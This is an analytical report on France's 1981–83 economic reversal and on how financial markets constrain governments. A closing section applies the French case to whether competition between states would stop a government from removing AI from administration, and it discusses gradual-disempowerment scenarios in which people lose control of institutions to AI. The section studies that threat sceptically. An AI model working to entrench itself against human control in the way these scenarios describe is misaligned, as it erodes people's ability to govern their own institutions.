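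Austerity and pay restraint helped lower inflation, which had fallen by almost four percentage points before oil prices collapsed in early 1986. Cheap oil and a falling dollar then accounted for much of the remaining fall. De Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry accept that France was partly lucky in its timing, but they also credit tight budgets. The structural deficit, which leaves out the effects of booms and slumps, fell from 3.2 per cent of GDP in 1982 to 0.7 per cent in 1987.

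In June 1982 Mitterrand had argued that France could not cure unemployment without reducing inflation. Inflation fell by two-thirds in the following years, but unemployment kept rising. Growth stayed below 2 per cent until 1986, and factories closed faster than before. French manufacturing output dropped from about 62 per cent of West Germany's in the early 1980s to 56 per cent of Germany's in 1992, though German unification accounts for part of that fall.

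The engineering group Creusot-Loire went bankrupt in 1984 after the government declined to nationalise it. Louis Gallois, then a senior official at the industry ministry, later called this a political turning point because it gave workers the impression that the government was going back on its word.

Employees bore most of the cost of lower inflation, partly because the Delors rule tied pay rises to the government's inflation target. In 1983 the target was 8 per cent but prices rose by 9.5 per cent, so a worker whose pay rose by the target lost about 1.4 per cent in purchasing power. In the summer of 1984 the government extended the rule to social benefits, so recipients also lost purchasing power whenever inflation exceeded the target.

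The historian Michel Margairaz believes the end of indexation laid the basis for "forty years of wage austerity". That may attribute too much to one decision, since later governments and employers could have chosen differently. The share of income going to wages had risen sharply after the oil shocks, and the recovery in profits at first only restored the early-1970s balance between the two. Still, de Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry find that the profit share kept rising throughout 1983–90, while unemployment stayed at around 9 per cent or more.

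### From a "parenthesis" to a lasting policy

Lionel Jospin, the party leader, told Socialists that austerity was a parenthesis (*la parenthèse*), meaning that the government would restore the country's finances and then return to its earlier policy. Fulla says he used the word to justify the plan of June 1982, while Galeazzi and Duchaussoy date it to 1983. Both accounts draw on interviews by the journalists Favier and Martin-Roland, so the date remains uncertain.

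Jospin's private papers are a better guide to when he gave up the idea. In November 1982 he urged the government to keep a "minimal dose of Keynesianism". In July 1983 he objected to Delors's proposal for a flat 2 per cent levy on all incomes, because Socialists believed in progressive taxes. By November 1984 he was telling critics in the party's leadership that "we cannot return to the policy of the first period".

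Socialist leaders disagreed in public about whether anything had changed. Institut François Mitterrand (2013) describes a struggle over the meaning of March 1983, in which the Élysée, the prime minister's office and the party leadership all denied that austerity departed from earlier policy. Mauroy had told Parliament the same, but in *Fête de la Rose*, an undated speech to party members, he called austerity a decisive turn for the left and the left's victory over itself.

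The people who wanted to go back were losing influence. Chevènement left the government in March 1983. In May he told a party convention that a party could have two policies, though a government could not (Chevènement 1983, *Se ressaisir pour réussir*). At the Socialist congress in October, his faction won about 18 per cent of the vote. The Communists refused to join the new government when Fabius replaced Mauroy in July 1984.

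Fabius made "modernisation" his aim and argued that private companies were better than the state at production and banking. His finance minister, Bérégovoy, opened up the financial system further than Delors had. *Socialist deregulation in the 1980s* (Eloire, 2023) examines how this happened, using 271 documents, mostly internal finance ministry notes.

Before the reforms, the Banque de France limited how much banks could lend each year, and the state subsidised almost half of all credit. This allowed the government to favour particular industries and keep their interest rates low. Between 1984 and 1986 Bérégovoy introduced several kinds of tradable short-term debt and let companies borrow directly from investors instead of from banks. He also created a futures market, where investors could protect themselves against changes in interest rates, and reduced subsidised lending by 22 per cent.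 The credit limits ended in 1987.

Bérégovoy presented these measures as a way to make borrowing cheaper. When his staff drafted a report on the measures, he told them to "avoid the term deregulation, focus on freedom and competition", probably to distance the reforms from Reagan, Thatcher and Chirac.

Bérégovoy was keener on financial reform than his officials were. Daniel Lebègue, the former adviser to Mauroy who now headed the Treasury, wrote in November 1984 that tradable company debt did not seem necessary, though he liked the idea of a similar instrument for banks. Expert reports had recommended financial reforms since the 1960s, so Bérégovoy did not have to invent them. But the notes contradict the idea that finance ministry officials forced liberal policies on reluctant politicians.

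Bérégovoy also made a stable exchange rate against the mark a central aim, and this became known as the strong-franc policy (*franc fort*). Chirac's government devalued the franc by 3 per cent in April 1986, less than three weeks after taking office, when it could still blame its predecessor. Mitterrand had refused to devalue when he took office in May 1981. After another realignment in January 1987, in which the mark rose by 3 per cent, the franc's rate against the mark stayed stable until 1992.

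The removal of exchange controls made a return to the policy of 1981 harder still. Drumetz describes three steps:

- **1984–86.** The government freed transactions linked to trade, and importers regained the right to protect themselves against a fall in the franc.
- **From 1986.** Residents could buy foreign shares and property freely, and French banks could lend some francs to non-residents.
- **1988–90.** Residents gained the right to hold bank accounts abroad, and banks could lend francs to foreigners without limit. A decree of December 1989 ended the remaining controls.

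In 1989 foreigners invested more in France than French residents invested in companies and securities abroad, the equivalent of about 38 billion euros against 24 billion. But foreigners' share of the government's tradable debt also rose, from almost nil in the 1970s to 35 per cent at the end of 1992. A government that alarmed these investors could now face higher interest rates on its own borrowing as well as a run on the franc.

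European law made the change hard to reverse. Delors became president of the European Commission in 1985, and in June 1988 the Community's governments agreed a directive that freed capital movements between member states. It allowed emergency controls for no more than six months. France could no longer use lasting controls to combine a fixed exchange rate with low interest rates at home, as it had in 1981–83.

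Later choices made the retreat permanent, and ministers made most of them when the franc was no longer in immediate danger. Mitterrand's decision of March 1983 did not require any of those choices. His government tightened exchange controls that month.

### The political cost

The left's electoral losses began before austerity. The right won all four parliamentary by-elections in January 1982, while the expansion was under way, and in March it won the elections for the councils that run France's *départements*. A year later, after the government's first austerity plan but before its second, the right took about 30 large towns from the left in the municipal elections.

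The table gives approximate shares of the national vote, in per cent.

| | Parliament, 1981 | European Parliament, 1984 | Parliament, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialists and allies | 37 | 21 | 31 |
| Communists | 16 | 11 | 10 |
| National Front | under 1 | 11 | 10 |

Mitterrand's poll ratings also fell, and by late 1984 they were the lowest yet for a president of the Fifth Republic. In March 1986 the right won a narrow majority in the National Assembly and Chirac became prime minister. Mauroy (1986), in *Discours de M. Pierre Mauroy*, told a Socialist convention that the election had confirmed the party as France's largest and noticeably increased its support. The party's support had grown since 1984 and the 1970s, but not since 1981. The government had switched to proportional representation, which reduced its losses and gave the far-right National Front 35 seats.

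Phenomenal World's *François Mitterrand’s Austerity Turn* (2021) links the National Front's breakthrough and the left's long decline to the change of policy. Austerity probably contributed, especially in industrial towns that lost their main employers. But unemployment had been rising since the 1970s, and the National Front campaigned above all on immigration. The Communist vote had also fallen sharply in 1981, before the Socialists changed anything.

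Election results show no large group of voters who wanted to return to the policies of 1981. Galeazzi and Duchaussoy write that the Socialist Party accepted the new policy but that public opinion did not. People may have disliked austerity without wanting the expansion back, and the defeats of early 1982 suggest that many voters had already turned against the government. After July 1984 the Communists were the main party on the left attacking austerity, and they kept losing votes, though their other problems, including their ties to the Soviet Union, may explain some of those losses.

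Some individual reforms had wide support. Public demand for retirement at 60 was very strong, and in 1986 the right left both that reform and the fifth week of leave in place. Voters could want to keep those gains and still blame the government for inflation, unemployment and higher taxes.

### Did France take a neoliberal turn in 1983?

Scholars disagree about this partly because they define "neoliberal" differently. Fulla adopts a narrow definition from the historian Quinn Slobodian, in which neoliberals design laws and international rules to protect markets from democracy. The French government, which had just nationalised most of the country's banks, hardly fits that definition. Others use the word for any broad shift from state direction towards markets, which fits France in the 1980s more easily.

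The idea of a sudden break became popular in the 1990s. Jobert and Théret argued that finance ministry officials had converted to free-market ideas, and they called the 1983 plan the "republican consecration of neoliberalism". The political scientist Peter Hall had at first distinguished the Mauroy government, which mainly tried to lower inflation, from a more neoliberal period under Fabius. By 1990 he was writing that few decisions had been as significant as the one made in March 1983.

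Another political scientist, Rawi Abdelal, connects the French reversal with the rise of global finance. He argues that a few French policymakers, including Delors and Camdessus, did more than the United States to create rules that let capital move freely between countries. The Community's 1988 directive supports part of this argument. But Fulla points out that Abdelal relied on English-language research and on interviews with the people involved, who had their own reasons to present March 1983 as a dramatic break.

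Historians who gained access to the presidential archives in 1999 found a more gradual change that began in late 1981, which Fulla calls a "progressive curve". He also notes that in some areas the state kept expanding its role after March 1983, for instance by protecting the large increase in the culture budget.

Asselain (2018), in *L'incartade socialiste de 1981*, takes a position between the two. He sees strong continuity between the policies of the late 1970s and those of the 1980s, but also a political break in March 1983, when the government reversed its priorities. In his view the failure of 1981–83 did more than any free-market argument to persuade people that there was no alternative to austerity and private enterprise.

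Other historians agree that France moved towards the market but date the main change later. Laure Quennouëlle-Corre, whom Eloire follows, dates the real break in finance to 1984–86. Descamps and Quennouëlle-Corre (2022), in *Introduction. Un libéralisme économique français*, point to Chirac's government of 1986–88, which sold state companies and cut taxes on capital and high incomes. Fulla stresses that even that government kept its most committed free-marketeers away from the main decisions.

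Warlouzet does see March 1983 as a turning point, but towards West Germany's example rather than Thatcher's. France brought its economic policy closer to its main partner's, which it could do without dismantling the welfare state.

The evidence best fits the view that March 1983 limited later governments' choices but did not convert France to the free market all at once. Wage indexation ended in 1982, financial deregulation began in 1984 and privatisation in 1986, so France cannot have adopted a complete free-market programme in March 1983. But because France decided to stay in the EMS, later governments had to hold French inflation close to West Germany's to keep the franc stable against the mark. This left them little room for another expansion like that of 1981.

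## When financial markets can force a government to change policy

When France tied the franc to the mark, it gave up much of its freedom to set interest rates, as any country that fixes its exchange rate does. The evidence is more mixed on whether markets can also force changes to taxes, benefits and public ownership.

### The policy trilemma

Obstfeld and Taylor (1998), in *The Great Depression as a Watershed*, use a rule known as the policy trilemma to explain a century of international finance. A government can have at most two of three things: free movement of capital across borders, a fixed exchange rate, and a monetary policy aimed at domestic goals such as jobs.

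Suppose capital moves freely, the franc is fixed to the mark, and everyone expects the exchange rate to hold. The Banque de France lends French banks an extra 10 billion francs to bring interest rates down. Deposits in marks now pay more interest than deposits in francs, so people sell francs for marks until the two interest rates match again. To hold the exchange rate, the Banque de France has to buy those francs with its reserves. It ends up taking back the 10 billion francs and losing the same value in reserves, and interest rates return to where they started.

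| | Exchange rate | Capital movements | Interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold standard before 1914 | Fixed | Free | Had to protect the exchange rate |
| Western Europe in the 1960s | Fixed, with occasional changes | Controlled | Partly free to serve domestic goals |
| Britain in the early 1980s | Floating | Free | Free to serve domestic goals |
| France, 1981–83 | Fixed, with three changes in 18 months | Controlled, with leaks | Partly free to serve domestic goals |
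| France in 1990 | Fixed, with no recent changes | Free | Had to protect the exchange rate |

France in 1981–83 had partial versions of a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and a monetary policy aimed at domestic goals. Obstfeld and Taylor call this the middle ground, and find that countries which pursued both an exchange rate target and domestic goals have almost always needed exchange controls or similar restrictions. They cite two statistical studies, one of 20 industrial countries and one of 61 countries at all income levels, which both found controls less likely where exchange rates were more flexible and central banks more independent. France had a fixed rate and a central bank under government influence, so its controls were typical.

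The middle ground had benefits while it lasted. Wyplosz shows that credit limits and exchange controls together kept French interest rates below inflation from 1973 to 1982. But cheap credit also helped keep inflation high, which made the exchange rate harder to defend.

The trilemma explains only part of the crisis, because it concerns monetary policy. A country with perfect exchange controls still has to pay for its imports. In 1982 the current account deficit accounted for more than three-fifths of the foreign currency France needed, and no choice among the three goals would have removed that need.

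The deficit alone was also too small to force a government to change policy. Obstfeld and Taylor measured the average size of current account imbalances, counting both surpluses and deficits, in 12 countries. Between 1974 and 1989 the average was 0.8 per cent of GDP in France, 3.2 per cent in Denmark and 5.2 per cent in Norway. The French deficit of more than 2 per cent in 1982 was unusual for France, but other countries had financed larger ones. Lenders were more wary of France because they expected another devaluation and could see that government policy was widening the deficit.

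### Why governments gave up exchange controls

The founders of the postwar monetary system expected controls on the flow of money across borders to be permanent. John Maynard Keynes, the chief British negotiator, told Parliament that the plan gave every member of the new International Monetary Fund a permanent right to impose them. "What used to be heresy is now endorsed as orthodox," he said. Within fifty years, the rich countries had abandoned most of their controls.

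In *The Obsolescence of Capital Controls?* (1993), Goodman and Pauly compared Japan, West Germany, Italy and France to find out why governments gave up capital controls. They argue that international financial markets and multinational companies had grown first, which gave firms two ways to resist controls. They reject the explanations that governments had changed their ideology or that power had shifted between political groups.

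Firms could evade controls on short-term money while staying in the country, for instance through a foreign subsidiary. They could also exit, by moving business abroad or threatening to. Exit gave controls a new drawback. If controls make it harder for a company to manage its cash or raise finance, it has a reason to build its next factory somewhere else. A government that wanted to stop speculation could therefore lose investment and jobs. Goodman and Pauly add that the burden falls most heavily on whoever cannot move, so workers might suffer most from controls meant to protect full employment.

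Enforcement could also become absurd. In 1985 Italian police arrested the archbishop of Brescia for carrying lire worth $20,000 as he was about to fly to Africa for a Christmas mission.

Wyplosz argues instead that the French government decided after the crises of 1982–83 to bring inflation down to the West German level, and that once it had done so it no longer needed controls to hold the exchange rate. This explanation fits the timing better, because the government tightened controls in March 1983, when evasion was already common, and began to relax them in 1984 as pressure on the franc eased. Goodman and Pauly's argument better explains why so many countries moved in the same direction and why none of the large ones went back.

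Both explanations suggest that a government today would find it harder to copy the French controls of 1981. It would have to rebuild an administration that no longer exists and restrict companies that are much more international than Renault and Peugeot were.

### Can investors punish a government without a currency crisis?

Some political scientists argue that business has power over elected governments even when the currency is safe. The best-known version of this argument is Charles Lindblom's 1982 article *The Market as Prison*. In a market economy, private owners decide whether to invest and hire, and nobody can order them to. If a reform makes business less profitable, some owners cut back, unemployment rises, and voters blame the government. Politicians who foresee these effects abandon the reform before business has to lobby against it.

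Lindblom called the market a prison because this punishment is automatic. Each owner is only responding to lower expected profits, so owners do not need to conspire or even have political aims. *The Political Economy of Charles E. Lindblom* separates this kind of claim about business power from his argument that the large corporation fits "oddly" with democratic theory. Someone could accept that corporations are undemocratic and still doubt that they can block reforms.

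If the argument is right, governments will never propose the most threatening reforms, so it is hard to test by looking at which reforms fail. Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, instead examined its logic with a formal model in which private owners decide how much to invest. They asked how far a government could redistribute income before investment fell, and found that almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners was compatible with continued investment, provided the government used the right taxes and transfers.

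The result depends on taxing only the profits that owners do not reinvest. Suppose an owner has 100 in profit and can earn 10 per cent by investing it for a year. The tax rate is *t*₀ this year and *t*₁ next year. An owner who invests gives up 100 × (1 − *t*₀) of spending now and gets 110 × (1 − *t*₁) next year. With a rate of return *r* before tax, the return after tax is

(1 + *r*) × (1 − *t*₁) / (1 − *t*₀) − 1.

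If the tax rate stays the same, the tax terms cancel and the owner earns *r*, however high the tax is. The table uses made-up figures.

| Tax on profits taken out | Spending given up now | Spending gained next year | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent in both years | 60 | 66 | 10% |
| 50 per cent in both years | 50 | 55 | 10% |
| 40 per cent now, 50 per cent next year | 60 | 55 | −8.3% |

A higher profits tax with a full allowance for investment makes owners poorer but leaves investing as attractive as before. An ordinary profits tax of 40 per cent, without that allowance, would cut a 10 per cent return to 6 per cent.

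The last row shows when investors do have power over a government. If they expect the tax to rise, they do better to take their profits out now. Przeworski and Wallerstein conclude that a policy that does not harm investment once in force can still reduce it while people wait for the policy to take effect. The wait may be long in a democracy, where parties announce their plans before an election and then need months to pass laws.

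In *Capital Taxation with Open Borders* (Wallerstein and Przeworski, 1995), the same two political scientists modelled an economy in which capital moves freely between countries. They found that a government with stable taxes could still collect substantial amounts from uninvested profits without reducing private investment. At a tax rate of 40 per cent, the state in effect pays 40 per cent of the cost of each investment and takes 40 per cent of the proceeds, so an investor has no reason to go abroad to escape the tax. Free capital movement tightened the limits on taxation only when investors expected taxes to rise. Wallerstein and Przeworski therefore doubted that open markets had caused the tax cuts of the previous fifteen years.

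France's experience fits the point about waiting. The nationalisation law came into force nine months after Mitterrand's election, which gave owners plenty of time to act. Pierre Moussa, head of the financial group Paribas, tried to sell majority control to investors in Switzerland and Luxembourg, according to Goodman and Pauly. On the broadest definition, capital outflows halved between 1981 and 1982, when the law was in force. The drop is weak evidence for the theory because tighter exchange controls could also have caused it.

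The model also leaves out much of what went wrong in France. Its economy has no currency to defend and no oil to buy. The Socialists also did not rely mainly on a tax that spares investment. Their shorter working week and extra leave raised the cost of labour, which lowers the return on a new factory whether or not the owner reinvests.

There is some evidence that governments respond when business invests less. Swank's *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations* covers 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984. After business investment was low, governments tended to cut the tax burden on companies. During economic crises, they cut it more and also cut personal income taxes. This is what Lindblom's argument predicts. But investment falls in recessions, and governments also cut taxes in recessions to support demand, so business power may not explain all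 of the link.

### What bond investors and rating agencies react to

Governments that borrow heavily also depend on the people who buy their bonds. The yield, which is the interest rate a government pays on its bonds, rises when investors want more compensation for inflation or the risk of default. If investors disliked left-wing policies as such, they could charge left-wing governments more.

In *Room to Move* (2000), the American political scientist Layna Mosley examined whether financial markets force governments to change policy, using interviews and a statistical analysis of interest rates in developed democracies. She found that investors put strong pressure on those governments over a few broad results, mainly inflation and the budget deficit, but gave little attention to how governments raised and spent their money. A government could have a large welfare state without penalty as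 long as it covered the cost and kept inflation low.

Mosley (2019) explains in *Reflections* that she found institutional investors for the interviews in professional directories or through journalists, wrote to them, and met those who answered. Most meetings took place in London and Frankfurt between January and June 1997, with another round in autumn 1998, after the Asian financial crisis. She took notes but made no recordings. Looking back, she would have reported more about how she recruited people and who refused. Investors who agreed to meet an academic may not be typical, and people can be wrong about their own reasons. The regressions are a useful check on both problems because they use actual interest rates and gave results similar to those from the interviews.

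By Mosley's standard, France in 1982 did badly on inflation and fairly well on its budget. Her findings suggest that investors would press the government to reduce inflation but care little whether people retired at 60 or 65, which is consistent with the reforms that survived after 1983. The comparison is limited because foreigners held almost no French government debt at the time and the pressure came through the currency.

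Geoffrey Garrett's 1998 book *Partisan Politics in the Global Economy* is more optimistic about the left's prospects. Using data on industrial democracies from the mid-1960s to 1990, Garrett found that open markets had not stopped left-wing governments from spending and redistributing more than others. Those allied with strong, centralised unions matched other governments on growth and jobs, although they paid somewhat higher interest rates. The unions mattered because they could keep inflation down by holding back pay across the whole economy in return for social benefits.

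French unions were divided and had few members in private industry, so Mauroy could not make that kind of bargain in 1981 and had to impose a pay freeze a year later. Garrett's findings therefore suggest that the French programme would have had a better chance in a country such as Sweden or Austria, where unions could deliver pay restraint from the start. They do not imply that it could have worked in France.

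Later research looked at the rating agencies, private firms that grade governments on how likely they are to repay their debts. Three of them, Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch, have about 95 per cent of the market. Barta and Johnston (2019), in *Entitlements in the crosshairs*, analysed the ratings these three gave 23 rich countries between 1995 and 2014. Other things being equal, countries that spent more on entitlements, such as pensions and unemployment benefits, had lower ratings. Spending on public employees' pay or on services such as education and health care made no consistent difference.

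Barta and Johnston trace this to the agencies' business interests. Investors often have to sell bonds when a rating changes, which is expensive, so they want stable ratings and no sudden large downgrades. An agency can offer both by giving a permanently lower grade to countries that would find it hard to cut spending in a crisis. Entitlements are hard to cut because the law guarantees them and many voters depend on them. Another test supports this explanation, since nearly all of the penalty appeared in the long run, while short-run reactions to higher entitlement spending were tiny or absent.

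This seems to contradict Mosley's finding that investors care little about what governments spend money on. But Barta and Johnston also examined bond spreads, the extra interest a government pays compared with a very safe borrower. Once they took ratings into account, entitlements had no further effect on spreads. So investors may be indifferent to pensions, as Mosley found, but still charge a country with generous pensions more because its rating is lower.

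The agencies also seem to treat left-wing governments more harshly. Johnston and Barta's *Arbiters or Meddlers?* (2017) examined more than 600 Standard & Poor's reports on European countries from 1999 to 2012. It found that left-wing governments received lower ratings even after allowing for economic indicators, a finding they developed in a 2018 article, *Rating Politics?*. This gap does not prove prejudice, because agencies may have been reacting to plans that the indicators did not yet show. Either way, a government is penalised for policies it has not yet carried out, which is the stage at which Przeworski and Wallerstein's model predicts trouble.

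Barta (2024) argues in *Rating Politics*, a summary of a book with Johnston, that these penalties have made the rating agencies central actors in global governance. The figures do not support a claim that strong. A lower rating makes a policy more expensive, but many governments have kept generous pensions and paid the extra interest.

Ratings can also hurt a government at home. *Sovereign Credit Ratings, Economic Information and Executive Approval* (Ballard-Rosa, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses opinion surveys from 33 countries that happened to be under way when a rating changed. People interviewed just before and just after the change should be similar in other respects, so a difference in their answers probably comes from the news. The researchers found that rating changes affected approval of national leaders. They had expected voters to treat ratings as an easy guide to economic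 competence, and to rely on them most when they had little other information.

This design measures only the immediate reaction, and approval may recover within weeks. It may also miss part of the effect, because agencies often warn of a downgrade before making it. Still, the study is evidence that market judgements can put pressure on a government through its voters as well as its borrowing costs. A government might give in to that pressure long before it runs out of money.

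### When pressure becomes compulsion

Financial markets put pressure on a government when they make its policy more expensive, and they compel it to change course when it can no longer afford to continue. Five conditions pushed France from pressure towards compulsion.

| Condition | France in early 1983 | What would have eased it |
|---|---|---|
| The government urgently needs money that it cannot create | France needed dollars and marks for imports and debt payments | Imports and debts payable in francs |
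| It has promised to hold a price that traders expect to change | The franc had to stay within its EMS band | A floating franc |
| Money can leave faster than policy can work | Traders moved in days, but a devaluation took 12 to 18 months to help trade | Larger reserves or tighter controls |
| No lender will wait without conditions | France had borrowed its reserves, and lenders were growing cautious | A long-term loan from a friendly government |
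| The policy itself increases the need for money | Higher demand drew in more imports | Pay restraint, or tax rises to match the spending |

Some of these conditions matter more than others. A government that needs no outside money, or has a patient lender, can withstand a lot of disapproval from investors. A fixed exchange rate and fast-moving capital mainly determine how soon the crisis comes.

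Financial markets can force a government to reverse policy even when its currency floats and it borrows in that currency. This happened in Britain in 2022. In September, Liz Truss's government announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. The price of long-term government bonds fell so fast that pension funds had to sell them to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England bought bonds to stop the collapse, but only for about two weeks. Within a month, a new finance minister had cancelled most of the tax cuts.

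Britain could in principle create the pounds it needed, but its central bank was not willing to finance the policy indefinitely. The central bank is therefore the most important lender for a country with its own currency. A government that controlled its central bank could have held out longer, at the risk of a weaker currency and higher inflation.

The last condition in the table helps explain which policies a government has to give up. The expansion increased France's need for foreign currency, but the government could pay for retirement at 60 in francs.

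## Would similar pressure stop a government from removing AI from administration?

A government that ended AI administration would mainly need human officials, whereas France in 1983 needed marks and dollars. Some writers on AI still expect competition between states to hurt such a government much as pressure on the franc hurt France's.

### The argument from competition between states

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., January 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state by small steps, without any AI system seizing power. In its account, institutions have served human interests because they needed human participation to work, and this reason disappears once AI systems do the same jobs better and more cheaply. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a critique of this scenario, describes its political end point as an effective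 bureaucracy governed by AI, with no means of democratic participation.

The argument that similar pressure would stop a single government starts with two neighbouring countries that let AI systems decide benefit claims, tax assessments and permits. One of them returns these decisions to human officials, who are slower and cost more. It has to raise taxes or spend less on something else, and companies wait longer for permits. Some of them build their next factory across the border. Tax revenue falls, unemployment rises, and within a few years ministers bring the AI systems back.

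Several works support parts of this chain. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states put their own strength first because they cannot count on help from others, and that automated labour could become the source of economic competitiveness. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar pressure inside government, where institutions that see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck remove it without anyone intending harm. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models whether competition drives firms to automate more than is good for them as a group. A small example shows what is required to extend that idea from firms to states.

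Suppose human decisions are worth 4 to a country's citizens and AI decisions save 2 in costs. A country that uses AI while its neighbour relies on officials also takes investment worth 3 from the neighbour. The table shows the result for one country.

| | Neighbour uses AI | Neighbour uses officials |
|---|---|---|
| Country uses AI | 2 | 5 |
| Country uses officials | 1 | 4 |

The country does better with AI whatever its neighbour does, so both countries use it and end up with 2, although both would prefer 4. But if only 1 unit of investment moves, both keep their officials. A country that keeps its officials then gets 3 if its neighbour uses AI and 4 if it does not, while a country that uses AI gets 2 and 3 in the same cases. In this example, the trap exists only if the investment at stake is worth more than 2. The argument therefore depends on how much investment would really move because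 of how a state makes its decisions.

There is little direct evidence on this question. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of AI committees set up by US states, found that economic competitiveness was a critical motive for creating them, and that ten of their reports discussed using AI to improve government operations. These aims are separate, since a state can want AI companies and a skilled workforce without believing that investors care who decides its benefit claims. *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition* (McBride, 2025) comes closer to connecting the two aims, calling bureaucracy a vital and neglected factor in the competition between states.

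The argument is also weaker for states than for firms, because a state can run an expensive administration for decades, as many do, while a firm whose costs are too high eventually goes bankrupt.

Jedlička objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose work or autonomy can organise against AI, and governments may respond. Jedlička also expects the European Union, the United States and China to adopt AI at different speeds because their institutions differ. A country loses less by keeping human officials if some of its main competitors do the same. But in the same critique, Jedlička describes lock-in, in which sunk costs and office routines make a choice hard to reverse, and imagines a bloc of companies and workers whose incomes depend on AI. Such a bloc could stop a government from removing AI even without pressure from investors.

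In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by AI's capabilities. If they are right, a country that adopts AI early would gain its advantage slowly, as its offices and companies reorganise. A neighbour with human officials would have years to respond, which France did not have in March 1983. But the same slowness would also delay a government trying to rebuild a human administration. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see existing institutions as a source of stability, but think they need serious reform.

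### What human decisions would cost

The more human decisions cost, the stronger the competition argument becomes. The yearly cost of restoring them is roughly

number of decisions × hours per decision × cost of an hour of an official's time.

In one small real case, algorithms in Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool determine how much government-funded care an older person can receive. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports more than 200,000 completed assessments in 2024–25. If a qualified official spent three hours on each decision and cost A$100 an hour, human decisions would cost about A$60 million a year, or about 0.002 per cent of a GDP of roughly A$2.8 trillion.

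A national benefits office is much larger. In a made-up country of 60 million people with a GDP of €3,000 billion, the benefits office makes 20 million decisions a year. An official works 1,600 hours a year and costs €80,000, including pension and office space, which comes to €50 an hour. The table varies the time per decision and the number of offices.

| | Officials needed | Yearly cost | Share of GDP |
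|---|---|---|---|
| One office, 2 hours per decision | 25,000 | €2 billion | 0.07% |
| One office, 8 hours per decision | 100,000 | €8 billion | 0.27% |
| Ten offices, 2 hours per decision | 250,000 | €20 billion | 0.67% |
| Ten offices, 8 hours per decision | 1,000,000 | €80 billion | 2.7% |

On the first line, restoring human decisions costs about a fifteenth as much as the French measures of 1981, which came to around 1 per cent of GDP in their first year. The government would have to create 375,000 posts to match the French figure. But a state that had handed most of its administration to AI could face an even larger bill, so removing AI becomes more expensive if a government keeps automating offices before it acts.

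The figures leave out recruitment and the cost of officials' mistakes. They also leave out what the government would save on software and on correcting the AI system's mistakes.

Paying for the change through taxes would give investors some reason to care. If a 25 per cent tax on company profits raises 3 per cent of GDP in this country, paying for one office would raise the rate to about 25.6 per cent, and few companies would move because of that. Paying for the most expensive case would raise it to about 47 per cent, even if no company moved or invested less. A government could reduce the effect by exempting reinvested profits, as Przeworski and Wallerstein's model suggests, or by taxing something else.

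Delay could matter more to investors than cost, at least for permits. If a company has committed €100 million to a factory and its capital costs 8 per cent a year, a three-month wait costs €2 million. A slower decision on a pension or housing benefit hurts the claimant but doesn't cost the company anything. A government worried about investment could therefore return benefit decisions to officials first, and hire enough staff to keep permit decisions fast.

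The expansion of 1981 also increased France's need for foreign currency. Hiring officials to replace AI would do so only slightly, because the government would pay them in its own currency. If they spent about a quarter of their pay on imports, staffing one office would add €0.5 billion to the import bill. The government might save foreign currency overall if it stopped paying a foreign company for the AI system.

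### The French mechanism, part by part

The idea of competitive pressure on states comes from the works on AI described above, but the comparison with the franc is this report's inference from the French evidence. No study has tested the judgements in the table.

| In France, 1981–83 | Nearest counterpart for a government removing AI | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A daily price that revealed distrust | Bond yields and the exchange rate, which also react to much else | Weak |
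| Holders who could leave in hours | Bondholders can, but companies need years to move | Weak |
| A promised exchange rate | None | Absent |
| A reserve that ran out | None, unless the government already relies on foreign-currency loans | Absent |
| Foreign creditors with conditions | The IMF, or a supplier that is also a large investor | Weak |
| Officials who presented one option as unavoidable | Officials and suppliers who call human decisions unaffordable | Strong |

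The franc had a market price, and the gap between interest rates in London and Paris allowed a rough estimate of the chance of a devaluation. No market prices confidence in a country's benefits office. Investors could sell government bonds, but the research on bonds and ratings gives them little reason to. Mosley's investors watched inflation and the budget deficit, and a government could pay its new officials out of taxes without changing either. Barta and Johnston found that spending on public employees' pay, which would rise if officials replaced AI, made no consistent difference to ratings.

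Companies that might object to slower permits or higher taxes can leave only gradually, by finishing projects, letting leases run out and building the next plant elsewhere. A government would have time to notice the loss and hire more officials. The French government did not have that time, because speculators could sell francs within the day.

A slow loss can still be serious. If removing AI lowered a country's growth by 0.2 percentage points a year, its economy would be about 4 per cent smaller after 20 years than it would otherwise have been. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with such gradual change, but the French case offers little evidence about it either way, because French policy changed in under two years and the most dramatic events involved the currency.

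The promised exchange rate was central to the pressure on the franc because it gave speculators a nearly safe bet. A government that restores human decisions might promise to settle every claim within 30 days and then miss the target, but no outsider would profit by making it miss. Investors would therefore have no reason to sell all at once, and there would be no reserve for them to exhaust. A country with a fixed exchange rate could still suffer a run on its currency for other reasons, and the government's opponents might then blame the new officials.

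Heavily indebted countries could realistically face lenders who set conditions. The IMF could ask such a government to limit its public pay bill, which would rule out hiring thousands of officials. For richer countries, the closest counterpart to such a lender is a company that both supplies AI and invests on a large scale. Digital Journal's *follow the ai money* reports that Microsoft's $19 billion investment in Canadian AI infrastructure raised questions about who should shape systems the government increasingly relies on. A company in that position could hint that it would build its next data centre only if the government remained a customer. There is no sign that Microsoft has done so, and it could not easily remove a data centre it had already built.

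Of the pressures that ended the French programme, only advice from officials could be as strong against a government removing AI from administration. Mitterrand's advisers told him that floating the franc would force France to turn to the IMF, and those who favoured floating had no detailed plan. Ministers today already hear that AI adoption is urgent. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) cites a White House memorandum of April 2025 that directed US agencies to "accelerate the Federal use of AI". The Blavatnik School of Government's *The 30-Day problem* warns that if democracies decide they must give up institutional checks to compete, they could win the AI race but lose their system of government.

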